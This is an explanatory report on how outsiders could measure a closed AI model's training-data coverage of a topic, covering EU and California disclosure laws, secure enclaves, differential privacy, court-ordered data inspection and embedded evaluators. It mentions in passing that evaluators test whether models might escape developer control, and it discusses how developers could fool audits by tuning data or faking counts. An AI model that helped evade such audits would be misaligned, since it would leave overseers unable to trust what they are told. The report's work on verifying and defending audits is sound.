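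By early December the Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It listed another 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it couldn't find one. Fourteen of these models were Google's, including Gemini 3.7 Flash. Four were from IBM's Granite family, although IBM had come first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Lab calls its list preliminary. Some of the missing summaries may be on pages it didn't find, or a single summary may cover several models.

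In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab counted 39 published summaries and 20 missing ones in August. The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the share of listed models without one hardly changed, at 34% in August and 37% in December. The Lab also reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled and that most of those using Common Crawl didn't give the version. Both omissions make it harder to build a proxy corpus that resembles the real one.

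### Enforcement so far

The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones, and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't get the information. The AI Office has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The European Commission puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

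Most large developers published nothing in the first months. Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI in January 2026 and found none. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't respond. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz replied that if small research teams could complete the form, well-funded companies could too. They have a point about the effort required, but a company with secret licensing deals and a valuable data mixture has reasons to delay that small teams like those at Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative don't.

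Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission questioned that month whether the leading companies were complying. The Commission took its first formal step in late August, when the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported requests to companies in the US, Europe and Asia on 26 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. They now have to supply summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines, and the AI Office can go on to evaluate the model.

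The requests went to companies that had published no summary, not to those with vague ones. The Greek news site Newsit, in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, but over hacking incidents involving their models. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the two companies questions and was assessing their replies.

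Outsiders can do little to speed this up. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55, which include publishing the summary. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel, and people who work with a provider can report it anonymously. A hospital that only uses the product has neither option, and neither does a novelist.

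Enforcement could still improve coverage estimates without any change to the template. If the AI Office insisted on actual domain names, outsiders could at least build a proxy corpus from the right websites. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but according to the notice, it won't check whether particular content was in the training data. A company could therefore satisfy the AI Office without anyone comparing its answers with the corpus.

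### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, whether free or paid. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 disclosure topics. Several resemble the EU's, such as the sources or owners of the datasets, the use of synthetic data and the dates of collection. Developers must also disclose the number of data points, but they may give ranges. A data point might be a token, a document or an image, so this number isn't necessarily N. The law doesn't require a breakdown by topic.

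The companies' answers are general. OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and divides the data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. An evaluator can't use it to tell whether one OpenAI model was trained on more text about the parasite than another. OpenAI gives about 2018 as the start of its data collection, but its EU summary for Astra gives a crawl period that begins in March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The two dates may describe different things, perhaps when OpenAI collected pages and when someone first archived them, but neither form requires companies to explain the difference. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups of data.

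AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law. The state would then have to persuade a court that a "high-level summary" needs more detail than the company gave.

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued to block the law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under three constitutional amendments, the First, Fifth and Fourteenth. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. It adds that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only general facts, which help people compare systems and judge where their biases and limitations might come from.

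In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law while the case continues. He reasoned in part that the disclosures help the public decide whether to use a model or rely on the information it produces (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), which is close to the argument for coverage estimates. But learning that a developer used public internet data doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on an answer about a parasite. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge accepted that datasets might qualify as trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI hadn't described its own specifically enough.

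xAI appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, described them as apparently sceptical of xAI's position. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and the constitutional questions will remain open either way.

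An earlier ruling on California's climate disclosure laws gives some idea of how courts might treat a law that required more. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the court decided on 9 November that the state could make companies report their own emissions, which are facts about their own operations, but probably couldn't make them report their suppliers' emissions or predict their climate risks. Counting passages in a company's own corpus seems closer to reporting its own emissions, while stating which topics a model will get wrong seems closer to predicting climate risks. The comparison is loose because a data mixture is often a trade secret, unlike most emissions figures.

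Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undermine present and future transparency rules. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief supporting greater transparency, in which the institute argues that AI companies control the public's access to information about how their systems work. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, writes that several states, countries and international bodies have adopted the idea of dataset transparency, most notably California and the EU.

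### What else would companies have to publish?

Companies could disclose more under the existing EU template, which has optional fields for dataset sizes, additional domain names and the method of counting tokens. The Commission can also revise the template, and the European Parliament has called for stronger transparency in a resolution to which the European Commission (2026) replied in July. But the resolution concerns copyright, and rights holders would probably ask for longer lists of works and websites. The European Federation of Journalists wants more detailed disclosure for copyright enforcement, and so criticises the template in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*. Longer lists would help with estimating coverage only if they also gave amounts of data.

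The most direct addition to the summaries would be the number of tokens from each domain or dataset, which would supply the w's. Outsiders could then estimate the mention rates for websites by counting mentions on the sites themselves, but they couldn't do this for a private archive. They would also have to guess how the developer filtered each site, and Orr argues that current mandates hide the practices and standards behind a dataset.

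Publishing tokens per domain would also harm developers the most, because it would reveal the data mixture and show publishers and attackers which sites are weighted most heavily. Reporting only a range for each domain's share would hide some of this information, but might not narrow the estimate to a single bin. With 15 trillion tokens and the usual rates, a share of 1% to 10% for the specialist archive means about 165,000 to 1.5 million mentions of the parasite, all in the top bin. A share of 0.1% to 1% means 30,000 to 165,000 mentions, which could fall in either of two bins.

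A topic histogram would divide the tokens by subject instead of by source. A developer might report that 0.2% of its training tokens concern infectious diseases, which would be 30 billion out of 15 trillion. The histogram wouldn't identify the publishers that supplied the text, but it would show how much the developer prioritizes code, mathematics or medicine, which competitors would like to know. The main drawback is that the categories have to be broad. The histogram would look the same whether the parasite accounted for a hundredth of the text on infectious diseases or a millionth.

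Errors by the program that sorts the documents distort narrow categories more than broad ones. Suppose that 0.01% of a corpus is about parasites, and the program finds all of it but also mislabels 0.05% of the rest as being about parasites. It would report about 0.06%, six times the true share. For a category that makes up 10% of the corpus, the same error rate would hardly matter. The histogram would therefore be reliable only for large subjects, whose coverage outsiders can already guess.

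The third option is to publish passage counts for a fixed list of terms. A regulator could choose several hundred ordinary topics from medicine, law, history and other fields, and specify how to count the passages, including how to treat aliases, copies and synthetic text. If the list came with test questions, the evaluator could fit her bins to the closed model's real counts.

A few hundred published counts would also improve her estimates for many topics that aren't on the list. She would still need a count for each of those topics, but the list would show how well a proxy corpus matches the secret one, which nobody outside the developer can measure at present. She could count the same terms in OLMo's public training data and see whether they come in the same order. If the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of counts is 0.80 across 200 medical terms, the usual 95% interval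 is about 0.74 to 0.84. That is clearly below the 0.95 that Kandpal and colleagues found between some public corpora. She could then give OLMo's counts less weight for medical topics, and more for history if the match there is better.

The list could leave out private names and dangerous subjects. Rounding each count to the nearest power of ten would reveal less about the mixture but make the check on the proxy less precise. A developer that knew the list in advance could add text about the listed terms to make its coverage look better, so the regulator should draw the terms at random after training ends. Of the three additions, this one discloses the least relative to what outsiders would learn from it. It would also be the easiest for a developer to fake, because no outsider could repeat the count.

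## How could evaluators measure coverage without the data being published?

A developer could tell an evaluator how many passages in its corpus concern a topic, such as a rare parasite, while keeping the text secret. It could count the passages for her, answer her queries through an index of the corpus, or let her run her own searches on its premises or on locked-down computers. A regulator with legal powers could also obtain the data or documents about it.

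| Arrangement | What the evaluator can count | What leaks | Main cost | Whom she has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer answers a list | The terms on the list | The list, to the developer | Building an index once | The developer, for everything |
| Query service | Any phrase, with follow-up questions | Every query, to the developer; possibly the data mixture, to her | Running the index and policing queries | The developer, for the index and the answers |
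| On-site or secure computing | Anything her program can measure, and sometimes the text itself | Whatever the developer lets her see or take away | Travel, legal agreements and code review | The developer, to supply the whole corpus; for an enclave, also the chip maker and the cloud company |
| A regulator obtains the data | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | The data or documents, to officials | Secure storage, expert staff and possibly litigation | The developer, to hand over everything; the regulator, to guard it |

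### What each arrangement can count

A list of terms takes the least work. At 20 milliseconds a count, an index can return 1,000 counts in 20 seconds, so nearly all the work is in building it. But the evaluator has to choose her terms in advance. If she lists the parasite's Latin name and most articles use its common name, she will find out too late to add it. She also can't ask how often the subject of a question appears alongside the model's answer, because she doesn't have the answer until she has questioned the model.

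A query service solves both problems, but it doesn't show the evaluator what the passages contain. Kandpal and colleagues had to read a sample of their matching documents to discover that 40% contained nothing useful about the question. To make the same check, the evaluator has to see some of the text or submit a program to examine it.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried the second approach with OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The outside evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the private dataset but invented contents. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and sent it to EleutherAI for approval. EleutherAI ran it on more than 200,000 private documents, inspected the results and released only a summary.

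The program searched for three fairly harmless biological agents. For "subtilis", a soil bacterium, it found 79% of the documents that EleutherAI knew to be relevant, and 79% of its hits were relevant. For "influenza", it found 57%, but only 21% of its hits were relevant. For "RSV", a respiratory virus, the figures were 60% and 11%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the ratio of hits to relevant documents, so a count of hits would have been about right for subtilis, 2.7 times the true number for influenza and more than five times the true number for RSV.

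EleutherAI measured accuracy against the documents it knew to be dangerous, so some of the hits it counted as wrong may have been ordinary web pages about flu, which would still count as coverage. An evaluator can't settle this from a summary, and EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure how well a search works before they run it on data they can't see. The dataset was also tiny compared with a leading model's corpus, and much of it came from public collections, so EleutherAI had less to protect than a company would.

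### Why evaluators have secrets too

The developer sees every query that evaluators submit in a list or through an ordinary query service, and in EleutherAI's demonstration the developer approved the search program. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators often need privacy as much as developers do. They use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information that the other wants to hide.

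An evaluator who asks a developer for counts on 200 topics reveals what her next test is about. The developer could add text on those topics to its next training run. If her queries contain parts of her test questions, the questions may also end up in the training data. A security agency may also be unwilling to tell a company which pathogens or weapons it is worried about.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software detected the official test from signs such as steering wheel position and air pressure, and weakened the emissions controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

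Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' information and pass on only what each needs. The intermediary could hold the query list, run it on the developer's index and return the counts. The developer would have to give up some control, which it has little reason to do while outside evaluation is voluntary. More simply, evaluators could hide 50 real topics among 950 decoys, which adds 19 seconds of computing time.

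### Counting inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave lets two parties combine their secrets on a computer that neither can look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into a chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. Someone who controls the machine, such as a cloud company, would find only scrambled data there.

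The chip also computes a hash of the software it is running, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash with a key derived from its secret numbers, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Both parties send their data only if the hash in the attestation matches that of the program they agreed on.

To count passages, the developer would send its index and the evaluator would send her queries to a program they had both agreed on. The program would return the counts, delete everything and shut down. Neither side would see what the other had sent. Both would still have to trust that the program had no security holes and that the cloud company and chip maker weren't working together against them.

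The pilots so far have tested models rather than training data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2 and questions from a biology dataset, both already public, so it protected no real secrets. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours.

In 2026, Trask and colleagues went further by testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the safety benchmark AILuminate. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, handled the questions and judged the answers. A separate test used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. The enclave ran on a single NVIDIA H100 processor. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing NVIDIA's own figures, and say that legal agreements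 and code review now take more effort than the hardware.

The protection was weaker in practice than in the design. Google couldn't run the model using only code that AVERI could inspect or restrict, and AVERI accepted this. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud computers, and signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust it in several roles. A counting program would avoid some of these problems because it is short and needs no trade secrets, so both parties could read all of it.

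The size of the index would be a harder problem, because most of its 105 terabytes would have to stay on encrypted disks outside the enclave's memory. The machine's operator could see which parts of the disks the enclave reads. Because the index is in alphabetical order, a developer operating the machine could work out roughly which phrase the evaluator had looked up. The program could disguise this by reading extra parts at random, but this would slow its answers.

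Cryptography can protect queries without special chips. With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts her query, the developer's computer calculates the count without decrypting it, and only she can read the result. The computer has to process every entry, because skipping part of the index would reveal that the answer wasn't there. Just reading 105 terabytes at ten gigabytes a second would take almost three hours per query. Encrypted queries are more practical for a precomputed table of a million agreed terms and their counts, which would take up only a few megabytes.

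### Adding noise to the counts

With either method, the counts can still reveal private information. Suppose 30,000 documents mention diabetes, and 29,999 of them don't mention a certain private person. Anyone who sees both counts can subtract to learn that exactly one document mentions both the person and the disease, even if the developer withholds all small counts.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. It guarantees that including or removing any one document hardly changes the probability of any answer:

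P(answer with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without it)

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. The developer chooses ε, and smaller values give more protection. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the document was in the corpus could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the answer.

If each document adds at most one to a count, the developer can meet the guarantee by drawing the noise x from the Laplace distribution:

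p(x) = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1, and 95% of draws are between −30 and 30. A true count of 30,000 will usually come out between 29,970 and 30,030, which makes no difference to a coverage estimate. A true count of 5 will usually come out between −25 and 35, and has a 30% chance of coming out negative. The evaluator would learn little except that the topic is rare, but that is enough to put it in her bottom bin.

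The UK government has used similar methods for other data. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot in which researchers could request counts, averages and other statistics from data held at different sites. An enclave added up the sites' figures so that neither side saw the other's. The system then added Laplace noise (ε = 1, standard deviation about 1.4) and hid any result below 5.

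Repeated queries weaken the protection. If someone asks for the same count 100 times and the developer adds fresh noise each time, the average of the answers has a standard deviation of only 1.4 instead of 14. The developer can store its first answer and repeat it, but someone could get a similar result by asking 100 slightly different questions. In the worst case, the ε values add up, so 100 queries at ε = 0.1 give a total of 10, and the 50% belief could rise to 99.995%. The decoys that hide an evaluator's real topics also weaken the protection.

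The evaluator has 600 questions to sort into bins. If the developer adds the usual noise to each count, the total ε is 60, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the total at 1, the developer has to split it among the 600 counts, which means adding much more noise to each. The table gives the chance that a topic with 700 matching documents will appear to have at least 1,000 and be put in the evaluator's middle bin.

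| Method for 600 counts | Total ε | Noise in each count (standard deviation) | Chance of the wrong bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, ε = 0.1 each | 60 | 14 | almost none |
| Laplace noise, protection divided equally | 1 | 849 | 30% |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | about 180 | 5% |

Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, does better because the amount needed grows with the square root of the number of queries. However, its privacy guarantee has a tiny extra probability of failure, set here at one in a trillion. With any of these methods, the noise would be too small to matter for a topic with 40,000 documents. The developer could also sort every document into exactly one subject and publish all the totals at ε = 0.1. Each document affects only one total, so publishing hundreds of them weakens privacy no more than publishing one.

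The guarantee covers one document at a time, so duplicates weaken it. If 500 websites carry the same press release, removing every copy changes a count by 500, which noise of about 14 won't hide. The effective ε for the release is 50 instead of 0.1. The developer should remove duplicates before counting, but deduplication may miss rewritten versions of the same story.

Noise of this size also doesn't protect the developer's commercial secrets. In the parasite example, a count of 764,250 reveals the specialist archive's 5% share of the training text, even if the count is off by 14. To hide whether it had used a publisher's 20,000 articles on the parasite, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of about 283,000 at the same ε, which would obscure most counts. Rounding and query limits are better suited to protecting the data mixture.

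### Training data in court

A court has already made OpenAI open its training data to outsiders. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar cases. OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs inspect the pretraining data for the models behind ChatGPT. At a hearing in September 2024, it said it had no tools for searching the datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided, and the court ordered it to set one up.

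News Plaintiffs (2026), a motion by the Times and the other news organisations asking the judge to penalise OpenAI, gives their side of what followed. They describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and say OpenAI refused to install software they had sent in advance and shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and results from one of the machines. The plaintiffs then spent three more months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them.

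They also allege that OpenAI had search tools all along and had already looked for their articles. The public version of the motion blacks out much of the evidence for this. OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August, the company told the judge that it hadn't misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

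The inspection did produce counts. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that, according to OpenAI's brief, the plaintiffs claim more than 10.8 million works and their own experts find that 6.3 million of them, about 58%, were used in training. The experts had access to real training data, so their count is far better evidence than any membership test run from outside. But they were counting the plaintiffs' works, so an evaluator can't use the total to work out how many documents concern a parasite. She also can't ask the experts to run another search, because they had access only for the lawsuit.

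Inspecting the data through a lawsuit would also be an expensive way to get a count. The Times alone has spent more than $28 million on its court cases against AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times, though inspection accounts for only part of that. On 2 November, the parties in the OpenAI case were still waiting for a ruling on whether it could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. For measuring coverage, access to the files isn't much use without an index. Building one takes days or weeks, much less time than the two sides spent arguing over searches.

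### What European regulators can demand

The AI Act requires providers to give regulators more information in confidence than they have to publish. Under Article 53(1)(a), a provider has to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the required contents, including the type and origin of the training data, how the provider cleaned and filtered them, the number of data points and their main characteristics. (Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm.) The AI Office could therefore learn some of the terms in the formula for expected mentions, such as the amount of data and perhaps the shares, but the Annex doesn't require topic counts.

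Article 91 lets the Commission ask for additional information it needs to check whether a provider complies with the Act. This might include counts on dangerous biology, because providers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce systemic risks. A request for counts on 200 ordinary medical topics would be harder to justify, since no duty in the Act seems to depend on them.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model and, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, appoint independent experts to do it. The article provides for access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, but doesn't mention the training corpus, so a company could argue that the corpus isn't covered. The AI Office's requests in August concerned public summaries and copyright, and the Commission hasn't announced that it has searched any training data.

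Data protection authorities have clearer powers over the personal data in a corpus. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives them access to all the personal data they need for their work, and to a company's premises and equipment. An authority could use these powers to search a corpus for people's names or medical details. But its job is to protect personal data, so it would have no reason to measure how well the corpus covers a topic such as a parasite.

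### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

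Evaluators won't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. These exclusions don't mention the training corpus, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators will be able to observe training. METR may therefore be able to search the corpus, but neither company has said so. If the ban on customer data covers the user conversations that Anthropic trains on, METR's count would omit them and be only a minimum.

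Evaluators could also have trouble publishing a count. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company can't share publicly for commercial reasons. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

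OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Reuters reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

These evaluators judge risks, such as whether a model might help to make weapons or escape its developer's control. Counting passages on a few hundred ordinary topics would be a small addition to that work if the company already had an index. It would also be easier to negotiate than a new service for outsiders, since METR's staff are already inside the company. METR could keep the counts secret and publish only their rank correlation with counts from a public corpus, which would reveal almost nothing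 about the data mixture.

### How could an outsider know that the counts are true?

A developer could report false counts, or accurate counts from a corpus other than the one it trained on. An enclave doesn't solve this by itself, because its attestation proves which program ran, but the developer could have loaded an incomplete index. EleutherAI left to future work the problem of proving that a remote search ran on the promised data.

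An evaluator can easily catch some false counts by checking them against each other. The number of passages that mention "Dante Alighieri" can't exceed the number that mention "Dante", and the counts for separate years of a dated archive have to add up to the total. An evaluator can include many such related queries without saying which ones she will compare. A developer that invented its answers would have to keep them all consistent, which is hard over thousands of queries. But these checks wouldn't catch a developer that counted honestly in a corpus other than the one used to train the model.

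The developer can first commit to a fixed corpus without revealing it. To do this, it computes a hash of each document, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until only one remains. It publishes this last hash, typically 32 bytes long. Changing any document would change the published hash, so the developer can't alter the corpus afterwards without detection. A billion documents require 30 levels of pairing, so the developer can prove that any one document belongs to the corpus by showing it along with 30 hashes.

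Commitments are already practical for a full training set. Fifteen trillion tokens come to roughly 60 terabytes of text, which a machine could hash in about 17 hours at one gigabyte a second. But showing documents proves only a minimum count. A developer that claims 700 documents about the parasite can show all 700 to a trusted checker and still hide 300 others, perhaps because they came from a pirated archive.

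A committed index can close that gap. It keeps all the matches for a phrase together, so the developer can prove that no others exist by revealing the first and last matches and the entries just outside them. The proof assumes that the index is complete and correctly sorted, which a program in an enclave could check once for all later queries.

None of this proves that the developer trained the model on the committed corpus. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to prove this, called proof-of-training-data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer records the training data in the order it was used, the training settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. A verifier can rerun a short stretch of training from one saved copy and check that the result is close to the next one.

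The verifier can also check the developer's claims about training order, because models temporarily fit data they were recently trained on better than other data. If the developer claims to have used a certain batch between two saved copies of the model, the later copy should predict that batch unusually well.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on small models, including GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The method can miss small amounts of undeclared data. This is a serious weakness for measuring coverage, because an archive with well under 1% of the training tokens can move the parasite to another coverage bin. The verifier also needs the data and the saved weights, the two things a closed developer most wants to protect. Rerunning 1% of the training costs about 1% of the original computing bill.

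Attested hardware could reduce the work this takes by recording the training as it happens. Each chip would sign a statement of which data it had processed and which program it had run, and a verifier would compare the statements with the committed corpus. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and all of them would have to sign these statements. The Gemini pilot used one chip to run a finished model, and Trask and colleagues name large clusters as the next step.

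A zero-knowledge proof would require the least trust. It mathematically proves a statement, such as "the committed corpus contains 40,000 documents with this phrase", without revealing anything else. Bucknall and colleagues cite two proposals from 2024 that use such proofs for audits, but both assume that the developer can see what the auditor is checking.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder than proving a count. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. A language model with a trillion parameters would be 100,000 times larger, and its training takes many steps. For now, proofs are realistic for a few counts on a committed index. To check that the model learned from that corpus, evaluators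 still have to rely on reruns, records and people inside the company.

### Selective answers and tuned data

Accurate counts can still mislead if the developer chooses which to share. Suppose an evaluator asks about 200 medical topics and the developer declines 20 as too sensitive. If most of those 20 are thinly covered, the other 180 will make the corpus's medical coverage look better than it is. To prevent this, the two sides can agree in advance on which subjects the developer may refuse, such as pathogens and private names. The evaluator can then treat any other refusal as a count of under 1,000, which removes the reason to hide a low count.

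A developer could also easily tune the data to a query list it knew in advance. If the list had 300 terms, the developer could have a model write 50,000 passages of 500 tokens about each. That comes to 7.5 billion tokens, or 0.05% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and would raise every term to the middle bin or higher. The counts would be accurate, but evaluators could infer little from them about coverage of the millions of topics that weren't on the list.

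Drawing the terms at random after training prevents this only if the developer has already published its commitment. The randomness should come from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery. Each new model needs a new draw because the developer has seen the old list. The commitment also has to cover post-training data and, if the developer built the model on an earlier one, the earlier model's corpus.
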